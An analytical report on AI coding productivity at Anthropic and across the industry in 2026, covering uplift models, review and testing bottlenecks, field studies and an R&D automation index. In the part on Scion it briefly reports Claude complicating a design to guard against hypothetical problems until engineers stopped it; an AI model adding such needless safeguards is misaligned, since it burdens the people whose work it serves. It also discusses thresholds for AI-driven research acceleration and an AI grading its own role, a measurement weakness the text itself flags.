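Some of the extra code is clearly useful. Anthropic reported that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer, and the engineer in charge estimated that the work would have taken a person four years. But Anthropic didn't save four years of an engineer's time, because without Claude it would probably have kept putting the work off. An earlier Anthropic survey found that 27 percent of the work its staff did with Claude was work they wouldn't otherwise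 have done. Such work is usually worth less per hour of human effort saved than the work people would have done anyway, which they had chosen to do first.

### Anthropic's output and its staff's estimates

Lines of code merged per engineer at Anthropic stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. They began to climb in 2025, when Claude could both suggest and run code, and climbed faster in 2026 as newer models worked alone for longer. In a July 2026 note for METR, the researcher Thomas Kwa puts them at 2.5 times the old level in the last quarter of 2025, 5.8 times in the first quarter of 2026 and 8 times in the second.

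Anthropic described the eightfold increase as the typical engineer's, but Kwa points out that it is a mean, the total code divided by the number of contributors. If nine out of ten engineers merged three times as much code as before and the other merged 53 times as much, the mean increase would be eightfold, while the typical engineer's would be threefold. Counting lines also ignores quality, so Anthropic warned that the eightfold figure overstated the gain in productivity.

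In March 2026 Anthropic also polled 130 people on its research teams, asking how much they produced with Claude Mythos Preview, a powerful new model, compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, while the earlier staff survey had found a gain of 50 percent. The March question covered the kinds of projects people would have been working on anyway, which should have excluded much of the work they took on only because they had AI. Anthropic still expected the true gain to be somewhat smaller, since many respondents may not have thought carefully about what the question meant.

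"Four times as productive" can mean several things. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, which Greenblatt wrote in April 2026, separates two of them. One is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. The other is how much faster everybody would have to work, at everything they do, to make up for losing AI. For example, a researcher might spend a day getting an AI to draw ten charts that would have taken ten days by hand. She can truthfully report a tenfold speed-up, but without AI she would have drawn only the one chart she needed and spent the other nine days on more valuable work.

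Greenblatt thought it very unlikely that Anthropic had reached 4 in the second sense. His low-confidence guess was about 1.55, or 1.75 for research engineering alone, and he believed that employees who had thought about it in some detail would put the figure closer to 1.5 than 4. He said that if he learned it was 4, his median estimate of the time until AI could fully automate coding would drop from four years to about 1.3.

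In May 2026, METR (2026) asked engineers and researchers how much AI had increased their speed and the value of their work, defined as whatever they, their team or their leadership would find valuable. The median respondent reported working about three times as fast, but the median gain in value was only 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the group. METR attributed this partly to people taking on extra tasks because AI does them quickly. If Anthropic's staff were reporting speed, and the same ratio held for them, their reported fourfold gain would correspond to a gain in value of about 1.9 to 2.7 times. This conversion is rough because the surveys covered different groups of people, and both relied on self-reports.

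### Kwa's model

Kwa tried to calculate researcher uplift, U, from the amount of code instead of asking people. U is the factor by which AI raises one researcher's total useful output. He defined it in the second of Greenblatt's senses, so an uplift of 3 means that AI is as useful as making every researcher do everything three times as fast, including thinking and meetings. This is worth more than having three times as many researchers, who would have to divide up the work and wait for one another's results.

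He started with the Cobb-Douglas production function, a standard formula in economics for output that needs more than one input:

Y = C^β × N^(1 − β)

Here Y is research output, C is the amount of code, and N is the amount of everything else a researcher contributes, such as ideas, plans and write-ups. The exponent β is the fraction of time the researcher spent coding before AI. Kwa assumed that AI helps only with code, so N stays the same. If the amount of code then grows by a factor of M, output grows by

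U = M^β.

He set β at 0.5, roughly the median of the values that people he asked found reasonable. With M = 8, the uplift is 8^0.5, or 2.83. Each doubling of code raises research output by about 41 percent, and an eightfold increase is three doublings. For the two earlier quarters, the formula gives 1.58 and 2.41.

The uplift depends heavily on β. It would be 1.87 if researchers had spent 30 percent of their time coding, exactly 2 at one third, and 4.3 at 70 percent. Kwa said he was quite unsure about β and held it at 0.5 for simplicity, so his claim that the uplift is above 2 in every version of the model rests on that choice.

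The formula also helps with a disagreement from the previous October. Greenblatt, writing for Redwood Research, had guessed that even if AI wrote 90 percent of Anthropic's code, engineers would be less than twice as productive, because AI lets people easily produce a lot of code with very little value. A commenter on the post said they would be surprised if engineers were less than about four times as productive. They argued that Greenblatt could be right only if the quality of committed code had fallen a lot, and said that good organisations hold engineers responsible for what they submit.

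A 90 percent share is compatible with both guesses. Suppose an engineer does the same work as before, coding takes up half of it, and AI does 90 percent of the coding instantly. A ten-hour job then takes five and a half hours, a speed-up of 1.8. Now suppose the engineer writes as much code as ever and AI's code is added to it. M is then 10, and the Cobb-Douglas formula gives 3.2 if coding was half the job, or 4.0 if it was 60 percent. The reader's point about quality is also weaker than it seems, because an engineer can submit careful, well-tested code for something that hardly matters.

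### Allowing for bottlenecks

Cobb-Douglas assumes a particular relationship between code and everything else. A researcher with eight times as much code may be held back by a shortage of good ideas, or may be able to use the code in place of some of the thinking, for example by testing every option instead of working out which is best. Kwa therefore tried a more general formula, with constant elasticity of substitution (CES):

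Y = [β × C^ρ + (1 − β) × N^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The new quantity, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. Kwa compares inputs with a low σ to left and right shoes, where more of one is useless without more of the other, and inputs with a high σ to butter and margarine. Cobb-Douglas is the case where σ is 1.

Let g be the factor by which AI raises the amount of code a researcher produces in an hour of coding. Nobody outside Anthropic knows g, but Kwa showed that if researchers divide their time in the best possible way, then

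M = g^σ / U^(σ − 1), and U = [β × g^(σ − 1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ − 1)).

Since M is known to be 8, choosing a value of σ settles both g and U. If σ is 2, for example, U is simply (g + 1)/2. The only g that makes M equal 8 is about 4.8, which gives an uplift of 2.91. A selection of Kwa's results:

| Substitutability (σ) | Coding speed-up per hour (g) | Time now spent coding | Researcher uplift (U) |
|---|---|---|---|
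| 0.3 | about 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23.3 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8.0 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

The uplift hardly changes from top to bottom because two effects nearly cancel out. If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers who get faster at coding spend less time on it and more on whatever is slowing them down. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must have become enormously faster at coding, which frees a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, they move nearly all their time into coding, so a much smaller speed-up explains the extra code, and the gain is again close to 3.

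The near-perfect cancellation is partly luck. For values of σ near 1, Kwa's approximation for the change in the logarithm of U is

β × (1 − β) × [(ln M)²/2 − ln M] × (σ − 1).

The part in square brackets is zero when M is e², or about 7.4, and Anthropic's 8 happens to be very close. For a much larger M, the choice of σ makes a big difference.

Kwa also used the eightfold increase in code to argue against a severe bottleneck. If σ were zero, research would need code and other work in fixed proportions. Researchers had spent half their time on other work, so even if coding took no time, they could at most double that work. They would then have no use for more than twice as much code, yet they produced eight times as much. A σ of 0.3 is possible in theory, but it would require Anthropic's researchers to spend just 3.5 percent of their time coding, which Kwa considered implausibly low. He concluded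 that σ was at least 0.5.

This argument works only if researchers stop producing code once it stops being useful. If ideas or reviewers are the constraint, people with powerful agents may produce the code anyway, and then we can infer little about σ from the 8. Anthropic's June report gives some support for this possibility. It described human code review as a new bottleneck and said that staff had come up with far more ideas, tools and simulations than the company could pursue.

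In another version of the model, Kwa divided code into low-stakes work, such as a quick script for a chart, and high-stakes work, such as the code for a large training run. He assumed that AI's speedup of high-stakes coding is only the cube root of its speedup of low-stakes coding, and that one kind is a poor substitute for the other.

In one case, researchers used to split their coding time equally between low-stakes and high-stakes code, and AI makes them 22.6 times as fast at the first and 2.8 times as fast at the second. They shift their time toward high-stakes code, and end up with about 12 times as much low-stakes code and four times as much high-stakes code. The average increase is still a factor of 8, but the code as a whole is worth only about 6.2 times as much as before, so the uplift is the square root of 6.2, or 2.49. The uplift rises from 2.33 to 2.66 as the low-stakes share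 of the old coding time falls from 90 to 30 percent. Kwa rejected shares outside that range as implausible.

### What the extra code is worth

All of these estimates treat a line of code written in 2026 as equal to a line of the same kind written in 2024. Kwa took three objections to this assumption seriously.

AI may use more lines than a person to do the same job. Kwa's only measurement of this came from METR's early-2025 trial of open-source developers. They thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. Ten of them wrote somewhere between 1.22 and 2.57 times as many lines when they could use AI. Kwa's central estimate, which he called "sketchy", was 1.83. Dividing the eightfold increase by 1.83 gives about 4.4, and the low-stakes and high-stakes model then puts the uplift between 1.84 and 2.08.

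The timing of the growth made him doubt that the effect was much larger than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code in late 2025, when output was 2.5 times the old level. Output has more than tripled since, and by his account the newer models are not much wordier than earlier ones. This is a good argument about wordiness, but Kwa also worried that researchers who produce code very quickly may stop reading it, leaving nobody to trim it.

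His next objection was that people may be writing a lot of barely useful code. He said colleagues at METR had built a tool for drawing the dependencies between a project's tasks, and had redone a project's entire statistical method just to check one result. He reasoned that if AI makes a task 25 times faster and a sensible person chooses to do it, the result must be worth at least 4 percent as much as the same amount of ordinary hand-written code. But that is a very low minimum. If half of an engineer's 800 lines are as good as hand-written ones and half are worth a tenth as much, the 800 are equivalent to 440, and the Cobb-Douglas uplift falls from 2.83 to 2.1. If only 250 are as good and the rest are worth a tenth as much, it falls to about 1.75.

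Researchers may also spend too much time writing code with agents because it can be more fun than planning an experiment. Kwa thought this problem would probably get worse as the tools improved. His argument about wordiness doesn't apply to this problem or to barely useful code, since both could easily have grown since late 2025.

Kwa was less worried about how Anthropic counts people. The company divides its code by the number of people who have submitted any in the past twelve months. If salespeople have started submitting a little code, they lower the average, and the true multiple for engineers is higher than 8. But Kwa noted in a footnote that if the gains were concentrated in jobs unrelated to research, Anthropic's research would have sped up less than his figures suggest. This seems to deserve more than a footnote, because Anthropic also builds products such as Claude Code, and a new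 feature may be valuable to customers without making the next model arrive any sooner.

The note is Kwa's opinion, and others at METR disagree with it. Nate Rush agreed that an uplift of 2 was plausible but thought Kwa had relied too much on a single measure. Rush argued that if AI's code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has closer to 2.5 times as much real code. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6, almost exactly Greenblatt's guess.

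Kwa also listed reasons why his estimate could be too low. If AI makes the rest of a researcher's work 1.3 times as productive, the uplift rises from 2.83 to 3.22. His central estimate for the effect of coding agents alone was about 2.5, and he thought the effect was probably above 2. There is little data on the value of the new code, so anything from about 1.5 to 3 seems reasonable for mid-2026. Kwa suggested that laboratories collect data on the quality of their code, which would narrow this range more than a better formula could.

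### From researcher uplift to the pace of progress

Doubling what every researcher can do doesn't double the pace of AI research, because researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. For modest changes, Redwood Research proposed this formula:

R&D speed-up = U^0.55 × K^0.45

K is the factor by which the computing power available for experiments grows. The exponents add to one, so a laboratory that doubles both its researchers' speed and its computing power doubles its pace of research. Setting K to 1 isolates AI's contribution. An uplift of 2.83 then makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace requires an uplift of 3.52.

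Greenblatt chose 0.55 by judgment and thought that 0.3 or 0.7 was also somewhat plausible. That makes a large difference:

| Exponent on researchers' work | R&D speed-up when U = 2.83 | Uplift needed for a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.37 | 10.1 |
| 0.55 | 1.77 | 3.5 |
| 0.7 | 2.07 | 2.7 |

Anthropic treats a sustained doubling of its overall pace of progress, caused by AI, as a sign of greater danger. Kwa quotes the company as saying in April 2026 that it was "well short of" this level and that the acceleration was "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment". He considered this consistent with his own estimate, because he was measuring what a researcher can do, while Anthropic was measuring how fast the whole effort moves. For the first quarter of 2026, the latest data Anthropic could have had at the time, his formula and Greenblatt's together give an R&D speed-up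 of about 1.6.

The more serious disagreement is over how large an uplift would double overall progress. Anthropic's Mythos Preview system card reported an average staff estimate of about 4 and said that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much, or about 40. In a formula like Greenblatt's, this implies an exponent of only about 0.19. Greenblatt was very sceptical. His own figure was only 5.3, even after he included the progress that comes from bigger training runs, which is about a third of the total by his estimate and which researchers can't speed up directly. A model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would need about 8, as he understood it. Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its figure. If that figure is too high, the company could cross its own threshold while believing it was still far away.

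Anthropic checked more directly by measuring whether its models were improving faster, as they should be if AI were speeding up its research. It combined their results on hundreds of tests into a single score and compared the recent rate of improvement with the earlier one. The recent rate was between 1.86 and 4.3 times as high, depending on where the comparison started. After interviewing the people responsible, Anthropic concluded that the improvement came from human research done without much help from AI. Without that finding, the faster rate would suggest that the threshold was close or already passed. The company admitted that it could say less in public about this finding than about its other evidence, because the details were commercially sensitive research.

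Staff also claimed early on, in several cases, that Mythos Preview had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated these claims and found that each contribution was real but smaller than it had first seemed, or different in kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. This supports the view that a large increase in the amount of work done can produce a much smaller increase in progress, though Anthropic acknowledged that it had checked only the positive claims and could have missed contributions that nobody had noticed.

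The company also argued that a dramatic acceleration would probably require AI that could replace many of its senior researchers, which Mythos Preview was nowhere near doing. METR objected to similar reasoning in an earlier Anthropic risk report, saying it overlooked the possibility that AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. Kwa's calculation shows how that could happen, since he gets an R&D speed-up of 1.77 with AI helping only with code.

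Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported that by August 2026 Anthropic considered its research significantly faster because of AI, but not yet twice as fast. The company was "less confident in this assessment" than before, according to SiliconANGLE, and Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reported that it saw signs of acceleration in its models' ability to do research by themselves. In the system cards for two newer models, however, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 did not cross its threshold for dramatic acceleration, and that the effect of Claude Fable 5.1 on its research was "in line with current trends".

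Progress can be fast even below the threshold, because the threshold counts only the speedup that AI causes. In Kwa's example, computing power grows eightfold in two years while researcher uplift reaches 3.52. AI has then only just doubled the pace of research, but with the extra computing power, research moves 5.1 times as fast as before.

### An output multiple of 45

If the 45-fold increase in Anthropic's prospectus is comparable with the earlier figures, output per engineer rose from 8 to 45 times the old level in the third quarter of 2026 alone, far faster than before. Anthropic may have changed what it counts, or its engineers may have started leaving large numbers of agents to work unattended.

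Kwa published his note before this figure came out. Putting 45 into his Cobb-Douglas formula gives an uplift of 6.7 and an R&D speed-up of 2.8. But 45 is far from 7.4, so the uplift depends heavily on σ, which measures how well code can substitute for other work. It is 3.7 with a σ of 0.5 and 12.2 with a σ of 2. The lower estimate also requires researchers to have become about 550 times as fast at coding, which is hard to believe.

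Even an uplift of 3.7 would take the R&D speed-up slightly above 2. With Cobb-Douglas and Greenblatt's exponent, Anthropic's speed-up stays below 2 only if the average new line is worth less than about 28 percent of an old one. Rush guessed that every 8 lines in the second quarter contained 2.5 lines' worth of real code, or 31 percent. The value of a line would then have to fall only slightly further by the autumn to keep the speed-up below 2, which seems likely if output really did grow more than fivefold in three months.

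## What happens to the extra code

Code helps a company only after somebody has checked, tested and released it. If those steps take as long as before, writing the code faster shortens the whole process by a smaller percentage than it shortens the writing, and unfinished work piles up before the slowest step.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a change to a program takes ten hours: five to write, three to review, and two to test and release. If an AI makes the writing eight times as fast, that step takes about 0.6 hours and the whole change takes 5.6 hours, which is about 1.8 times as fast as before. Even if the writing took no time, the other steps would still take five hours, so the whole change could be at most twice as fast.

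This is an example of Amdahl's law. The computer architect Gene Amdahl argued in 1967 that adding processors to a computer speeds up a program less than people expect, because some of the work can't be shared out. If one step takes up a fraction p of the time and becomes s times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times as fast. Here p is 0.5 and s is 8, which gives 1.78. Kwa's formulas for researchers are mostly more forgiving, because they let plentiful code stand in for some of the other work.

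The law holds the other steps constant, but AI can slow them down. Reviewers may face a longer queue and code that its own author doesn't fully understand. If review takes six hours instead of three, the total is 8.6 hours and the speedup is only 1.16 times. Another hour and a half of review would eliminate the speedup.

These sums describe how long one change takes, not how many changes a team can finish, since an engineer can start on something else while the tests run. If testing and release need no human attention, the human work on each change falls from eight hours to 3.6, and the same team can finish 2.2 times as many changes. If review time has doubled, the team can finish only 1.2 times as many.

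### Three field studies

Jellyfish sells software that companies use to track their engineers' work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, used its records to study 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026. The records contain about 300 million events, such as saving code, finishing a task or attending a meeting. Firms adopted AI tools at different times, partly because security checks and legal approval took longer at some than at others. Chen and Stratton compared firms that had adopted the tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all. This method, a staggered difference-in-differences design, works if the firms would have followed similar paths without AI.

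Coding agents raised the number of lines added by 30 percent, commits by 20 percent and pull requests by 23 percent. Chen and Stratton measured output by counting completed tasks, which firms close once the code is in use, and completed projects. Neither rose by a statistically significant amount, and for agents the data rule out a rise of more than 12 percent. They found no sign that tasks had become bigger, which could have hidden a rise in output.

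They attribute the gap to review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. One reason for caution is that agents were still new at many firms in March 2026, so some projects that benefited from them may not have been finished.

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found a much bigger rise in coding, but the increase was again smaller in what reached users. They combined public activity on GitHub with Microsoft's records of who used which AI tools, covering more than 100,000 developers. They matched each developer who took up a tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing them with people in the same week would have been less reliable, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

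The table shows the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

| What the researchers counted | Level after adoption (before = 1) |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues attribute the decline to human bottlenecks. They estimate an elasticity of substitution (σ in Kwa's model) of 0.25 between one stage's output and the human effort in the next. That is lower than the 0.5 that Kwa considered the minimum for Anthropic's researchers, but his figure was for substitution between code and the rest of a researcher's work. Review can't be the whole explanation, because the steepest drop in the table is between lines and commits, before review begins. Wordy code and large generated files may account for some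 of that drop.

The paper also covers four places where people get software, including Apple's and Google's app stores. New apps have become more common since mid-2025, but their total use in the first three months after release hasn't risen, and a larger share attract hardly any users. The apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data don't cover software that companies build for internal use or sell to other businesses, which is a large part of the industry.

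The third study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), tracked 802 developers at a single company until April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer gave engineers twelve months to double the number of pull requests they merged. By April 2026 the average active developer was submitting 44.3 pull requests a month, up from 21.2 in early 2025, and the company attributed about 90 percent of all pull requests to AI.

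It is less clear how much of the doubling AI caused. When He and colleagues compared developers who adopted AI with coworkers in the same months, their cautious estimate was that adoption multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase reached everyone at once in early 2026, and the researchers couldn't tell whether better AI caused it. Adopting AI raised output by 44 percent in repositories created since 2022 but by only about 12 percent in older ones, and the smaller gain could be due to chance.

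The median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61, so people don't seem to have split their work into smaller pieces, which a target like this tempts them to do. But spending on Claude Code also rose, from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026, so the cost per pull request went up more than tenfold.

Reviewers bore much of the burden. The total number of pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The company coped mainly by using AI reviewers:

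| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| An AI review | 19% | 84% |

Pull requests written by AI took about 20 percent longer to get from the first human review to merging than the same author's other pull requests of similar size. Even so, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change didn't rise.

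### Where the studies agree and conflict

All three studies found that AI leads to more pull requests, but they differ widely on how many more, partly because they covered different groups of engineers. Chen and Stratton averaged over whole firms, including engineers who may never have opened the tools, while Demirer and colleagues measured people who had started using them. The company that He and colleagues studied set no limit on AI spending, and they consider its results closer to an upper bound than to an industry average.

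The studies conflict more directly over revisions. Chen and Stratton found that reviewers sent more changes back, while He and colleagues found that AI-written pull requests went through no more rounds of review than human-written ones. The AI-written code at the company He and colleagues studied may have been better, or its overloaded reviewers may have stopped asking for changes.

The doubling at that company is consistent with the weak effect on output elsewhere. He and colleagues counted pull requests and acknowledged that they couldn't show the value of the added code. A company in the Jellyfish data could also have doubled its pull requests while finishing few extra projects.

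Figures from two companies differ on whether developers who merge more code finish proportionally more work. Faros AI, which sells tools for measuring engineering teams, compared teams by how heavily they used AI. According to *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026), the heavy users merged 98 percent more pull requests but completed only 21 percent more tasks, and review took 91 percent longer. Salesforce, by contrast, reports that its developers each merged 88.1 percent more pull requests in July than a year earlier and completed 90.5 percent more work items.

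| Source | Population | Pull requests | Finished work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and Stratton | 718 firms | +23% | No clear rise; 12% at most |
| Demirer and colleagues | 100,000+ GitHub developers | +150% | Releases +30% |
| He and colleagues | One company | +46% to +109% | Not measured |
| Faros AI | 1,255 teams | +98% | Tasks +21% |
| Salesforce | Its own developers | +88% | Work items +91% |

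Salesforce sells AI agents to businesses, so it has a reason to publicise a success. It compared one July with the previous July, so its figures include the effects of everything else that changed that year. Engineers may also have started dividing their work into smaller items. The independent studies deserve more weight, though they don't rule out that a few well-organised companies get much more out of AI than the average.

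### Review and testing at Anthropic

Anthropic's engineers have run into these limits while producing far more code than most engineers do. Fiona Fung, who manages the teams behind Claude Code and Cowork, said in June 2026, "Coding is no longer the bottleneck" (Richmond, 2026, *Anthropic Technical Expert*). In its own report that month, Anthropic was more guarded, warning that review would hold up AI development if people couldn't read code as fast as Claude wrote it.

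Anthropic now has Claude review every proposed code change before it can merge. The company went back over the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its chatbot's website, and found that this review would have caught roughly a third of them. Skilled engineers had missed those bugs, so the AI reviewer does seem to add something to human review, though about two thirds would still have reached users. The reviewer's value also depends on how often it raises false alarms, which this figure doesn't measure.

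Testing also came under strain. In continuous integration (CI), servers automatically run a set of tests whenever somebody submits new code. *Agentic coding is straining CI*, an Anthropic engineering post from September 2026, reports that the number of CI jobs rose 25-fold in six months. To save computing power, Anthropic had built a service that selects only the tests a change could affect. Its engineers patched the service three times before they found a lasting solution.

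Galbraith (2026) explains in *CI is changing* that the service had become too slow for the volume of jobs, so Anthropic was often rerunning tests unnecessarily. Galbraith works for a company that sells faster CI, and claims that every team now has this problem. That is probably an exaggeration, but he gives a second detailed example. Linear, which makes project management software, made about a dozen small improvements that cut the wait for tests to about five minutes, while running four times as many tests.

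By October, Anthropic's engineers were calling this kind of infrastructure the bottleneck. Anthropic (2026) reported that it merged about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day as of September. The second figure seems to describe the busiest day. The company's chart, reproduced in *Redesigning source control at Anthropic* (Willison, 2026), peaks at 30,401 on 9 September and shows about 17,000 a day earlier that month. Anthropic also replaced its review tool over the summer, so a "change" may not be quite the same unit in both months. The growth is still very large. Reading 30,000 changes at ten minutes each would take 5,000 hours, a full day's work for 625 people.

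### The quality of the code

Anthropic also says that Claude's code has become as good as its engineers' code. It distinguishes whether code works from whether another engineer can understand it and build on it, and its evidence on the second point is staff opinion. Many employees thought Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and roughly equal by June 2026, but employees didn't all agree.

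Anthropic measures how often Claude finishes a task without the user having to correct it. On the most open-ended tasks, the success rate reached 76 percent in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. Another copy of Claude judges which sessions succeeded, so the level is less trustworthy than the trend. A task can also look finished but cause trouble months later.

A more concrete case came in September, when Claude wrote fixes in more than 3,000 changes that made claude.ai about three times as fast in two weeks, with no reports of changes being withdrawn (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude.ai is about 3x faster after 3,000+ changes*). This is impressive, but such work is well suited to an agent because speed is easy to measure.

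The independent evidence is mixed. At the company that He and colleagues studied, engineers did not reverse a larger share of changes than before. They were also no more likely to follow an AI-written pull request with a bug fix than with a new feature. The researchers see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they don't rule out slower damage. Few faults lead anyone to reverse a whole change, and engineers may have given AI the safer work.

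Earlier research, which He and colleagues summarise, gives more reason for concern. Some studies found that AI adds complexity and technical debt, meaning shortcuts that make later changes harder, and that programmers rewrite agents' code more often. But a controlled experiment found that developers had no more trouble building on code written with AI's help than on other code. In the Faros data that *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* cites, teams that used AI heavily had 9 percent more bugs. They also merged 98 percent more pull requests, so bugs per pull request may have fallen by almost half.

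Security is harder to judge, because a weakness can sit in a program for years before anyone attacks it. Until then, it wouldn't show up in counts of reversed changes or in the app ratings and downloads that Demirer and colleagues used. AI is good at finding such weaknesses. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model found more than ten thousand serious ones in widely used software in the first weeks of a project called Glasswing. That doesn't show that AI puts fewer of them into new code. The project also created another queue, because people couldn't repair the weaknesses as fast as the model found them.

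Even if Claude's code is as good as human code line for line, a company that merges far more of it will have more faults. Suppose the amount of code grows eightfold and each line is as likely as before to cause an incident. An AI reviewer that catches a third of the bugs would leave 5.3 times as many incidents as before. The reviewer would have to catch seven eighths of the bugs to keep the number of incidents constant.

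### Whether AI can take over review

These bottlenecks may be temporary if AI takes over the other steps too. If AI also made review eight times as fast in the ten-hour example, the total would fall to three hours, a 3.3-fold speedup. But testing and release would then take up two thirds of the time and become the next bottleneck.

Anthropic has shown that engineers can remove some bottlenecks quickly. Its growing codebase had overwhelmed Git, the standard program for tracking versions of code. Seven people therefore built a replacement called Scion and a new review tool, and moved the company onto both in five months. Newman (2026), in *Anthropic's Scion*, compares this with a similar Google project that took a larger team more than four years, though he grants that Google's task was harder. Scion needs a two-hundredth of the computing resources that the system it replaced did.

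But a version-control system is a fairly favourable case, because engineers can test whether it stores files correctly and how fast it runs. Reviewers also have to judge whether a change is a good idea and whether it will make later work harder, which tests can't settle. Anthropic's engineers had this problem while building Scion. In a passage Willison quotes, they found that having AI models search the design for flaws was very effective but sometimes "myopic". Skilled engineers had to stop Claude from complicating the system to guard against hypothetical problems.

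Most programmers haven't handed code review over to AI either. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) reports that only 1 percent of survey respondents had never used AI for reviewing, and 79 percent used it to understand pull requests or guide their review. Between 39 and 46 percent had it draft comments for a person to check, but only 13 to 23 percent let it write comments by itself. The paper's interviews suggest that a growing pile of pull requests may be pushing people to use AI for review.

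Where people do review less, it's hard to tell whether AI has taken over the work or nobody is doing it. The 84 percent AI coverage that He and colleagues found is consistent with both, because they didn't test how good the AI's reviews were. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. A second person had reviewed about 80 percent of the pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-written ones was typically about eight points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a small number of very productive people probably caused it. For people who run fleets of agents, the rate was already low in early 2024, at about 50 percent. It has since fallen below 30 percent, and they now produce much more code.

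Reviewing code also shows engineers what their colleagues have changed, and an AI reviewer doesn't replace that. According to InfoQ, the Claude Code team has let one pull request go through more than fifty rounds of review overnight, and it says that nobody keeps a complete mental model of the codebase. This saves the engineers a great deal of reading, but when the AI reviewer misses a fault, the person who repairs it may be seeing that code for the first time.

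## How much research engineering AI does by itself

An AI can write all the code for an experiment while a person chooses the question, designs the experiment to answer it, and judges whether to believe the result. Counting the lines of code each wrote leaves out the person's work.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. In a typical session, the person made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of the decisions about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew the subject well, presumably because they could describe a bigger job precisely enough to hand it over.

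Work at an AI laboratory divides into research engineering and research judgment. Research engineering is the programming, infrastructure work and running of experiments needed to carry out a study. Research judgment is choosing which problems and experiments are worth pursuing and which results to trust. In its June 2026 report, Anthropic compared this range of work to the stages of a career. A new employee might be told to repair a broken export button. More experienced employees must work out for themselves how to find out why the network slows down under heavy load. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. Anthropic thought Claude could repair the button and investigate the network but was still much worse than people at choosing goals.

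### Anthropic's automation index

In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, Anthropic reported the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much of this work Claude had taken over. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from its research and development and sorted them into 542 kinds of work. It then graded how automated the work was, with Claude doing most of the grading.

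The levels run from AL0, where AI has no part in the work, to AL5, where AI does it fully autonomously. In between, AI's role grows until it collaborates with people and then leads the work. Suppose a training run has slowed down. At AL0, an engineer finds the cause alone. In a collaboration, the engineer and Claude might both suggest causes and share the testing. If Claude leads, it might run the whole investigation and propose a fix while the engineer answers questions and approves the change. At AL5, Claude would find and fix the problem without human help.

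| AI's part in the work | Share of Anthropic's R&D, August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does it fully autonomously | None |
| Leads | 26% |
| Collaborates but doesn't lead | At least 64% |
| Smaller part or none | Less than 10% |

The third row follows from Anthropic's statement that AI at least collaborated on more than 90 percent of the work. In February, AI had led less than 1 percent.

Claude was writing about nine tenths of Anthropic's code by then. That figure is compatible with the index, although the two give very different pictures of the company. An engineer may direct Claude closely all day without typing any code. Claude then writes all of that engineer's code but is still a collaborator.

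Part of the jump from under 1 percent to 26 percent may come from the use of a graded scale. If Claude's contribution to many kinds of work grew from slightly less than the person's to slightly more, all of them could move from "collaborates" to "leads" within a few months, making a modest improvement look sudden.

This makes the index risky to extrapolate. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a projection by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by the middle of 2027 and comes close to automating all of it by the end of that year. But two measurements can't determine which curve is right, and other curves through the same two figures give quite different dates. If AI's share keeps rising by 25 points every six months, it reaches 51 percent in February 2027. If the ratio of AI-led work to other work keeps growing by the same factor,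 as often happens when a new technology spreads, the share reaches about 92 percent that month.

The percentage also weights work by its volume rather than its importance. Anthropic's June report put direction-setting at a single-digit percentage of the work. AI could therefore lead more than 90 percent of a laboratory's research and development while people still made nearly every decision about its direction.

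### Claude as the grader

Sampling error is a minor problem for the index. Even if the 542 nodes were the whole sample, it would shift the 26 percent figure by less than four points either way. A bigger problem is that Claude was mostly grading its own role.

Claude may have graded itself too generously or too strictly. It may also have had more evidence of the AI's work than of the researchers'. A coding agent leaves a detailed record of every command it runs and every file it changes, while a researcher may settle the important question in an unrecorded conversation. A grader working from written records would probably conclude too often that AI was leading.

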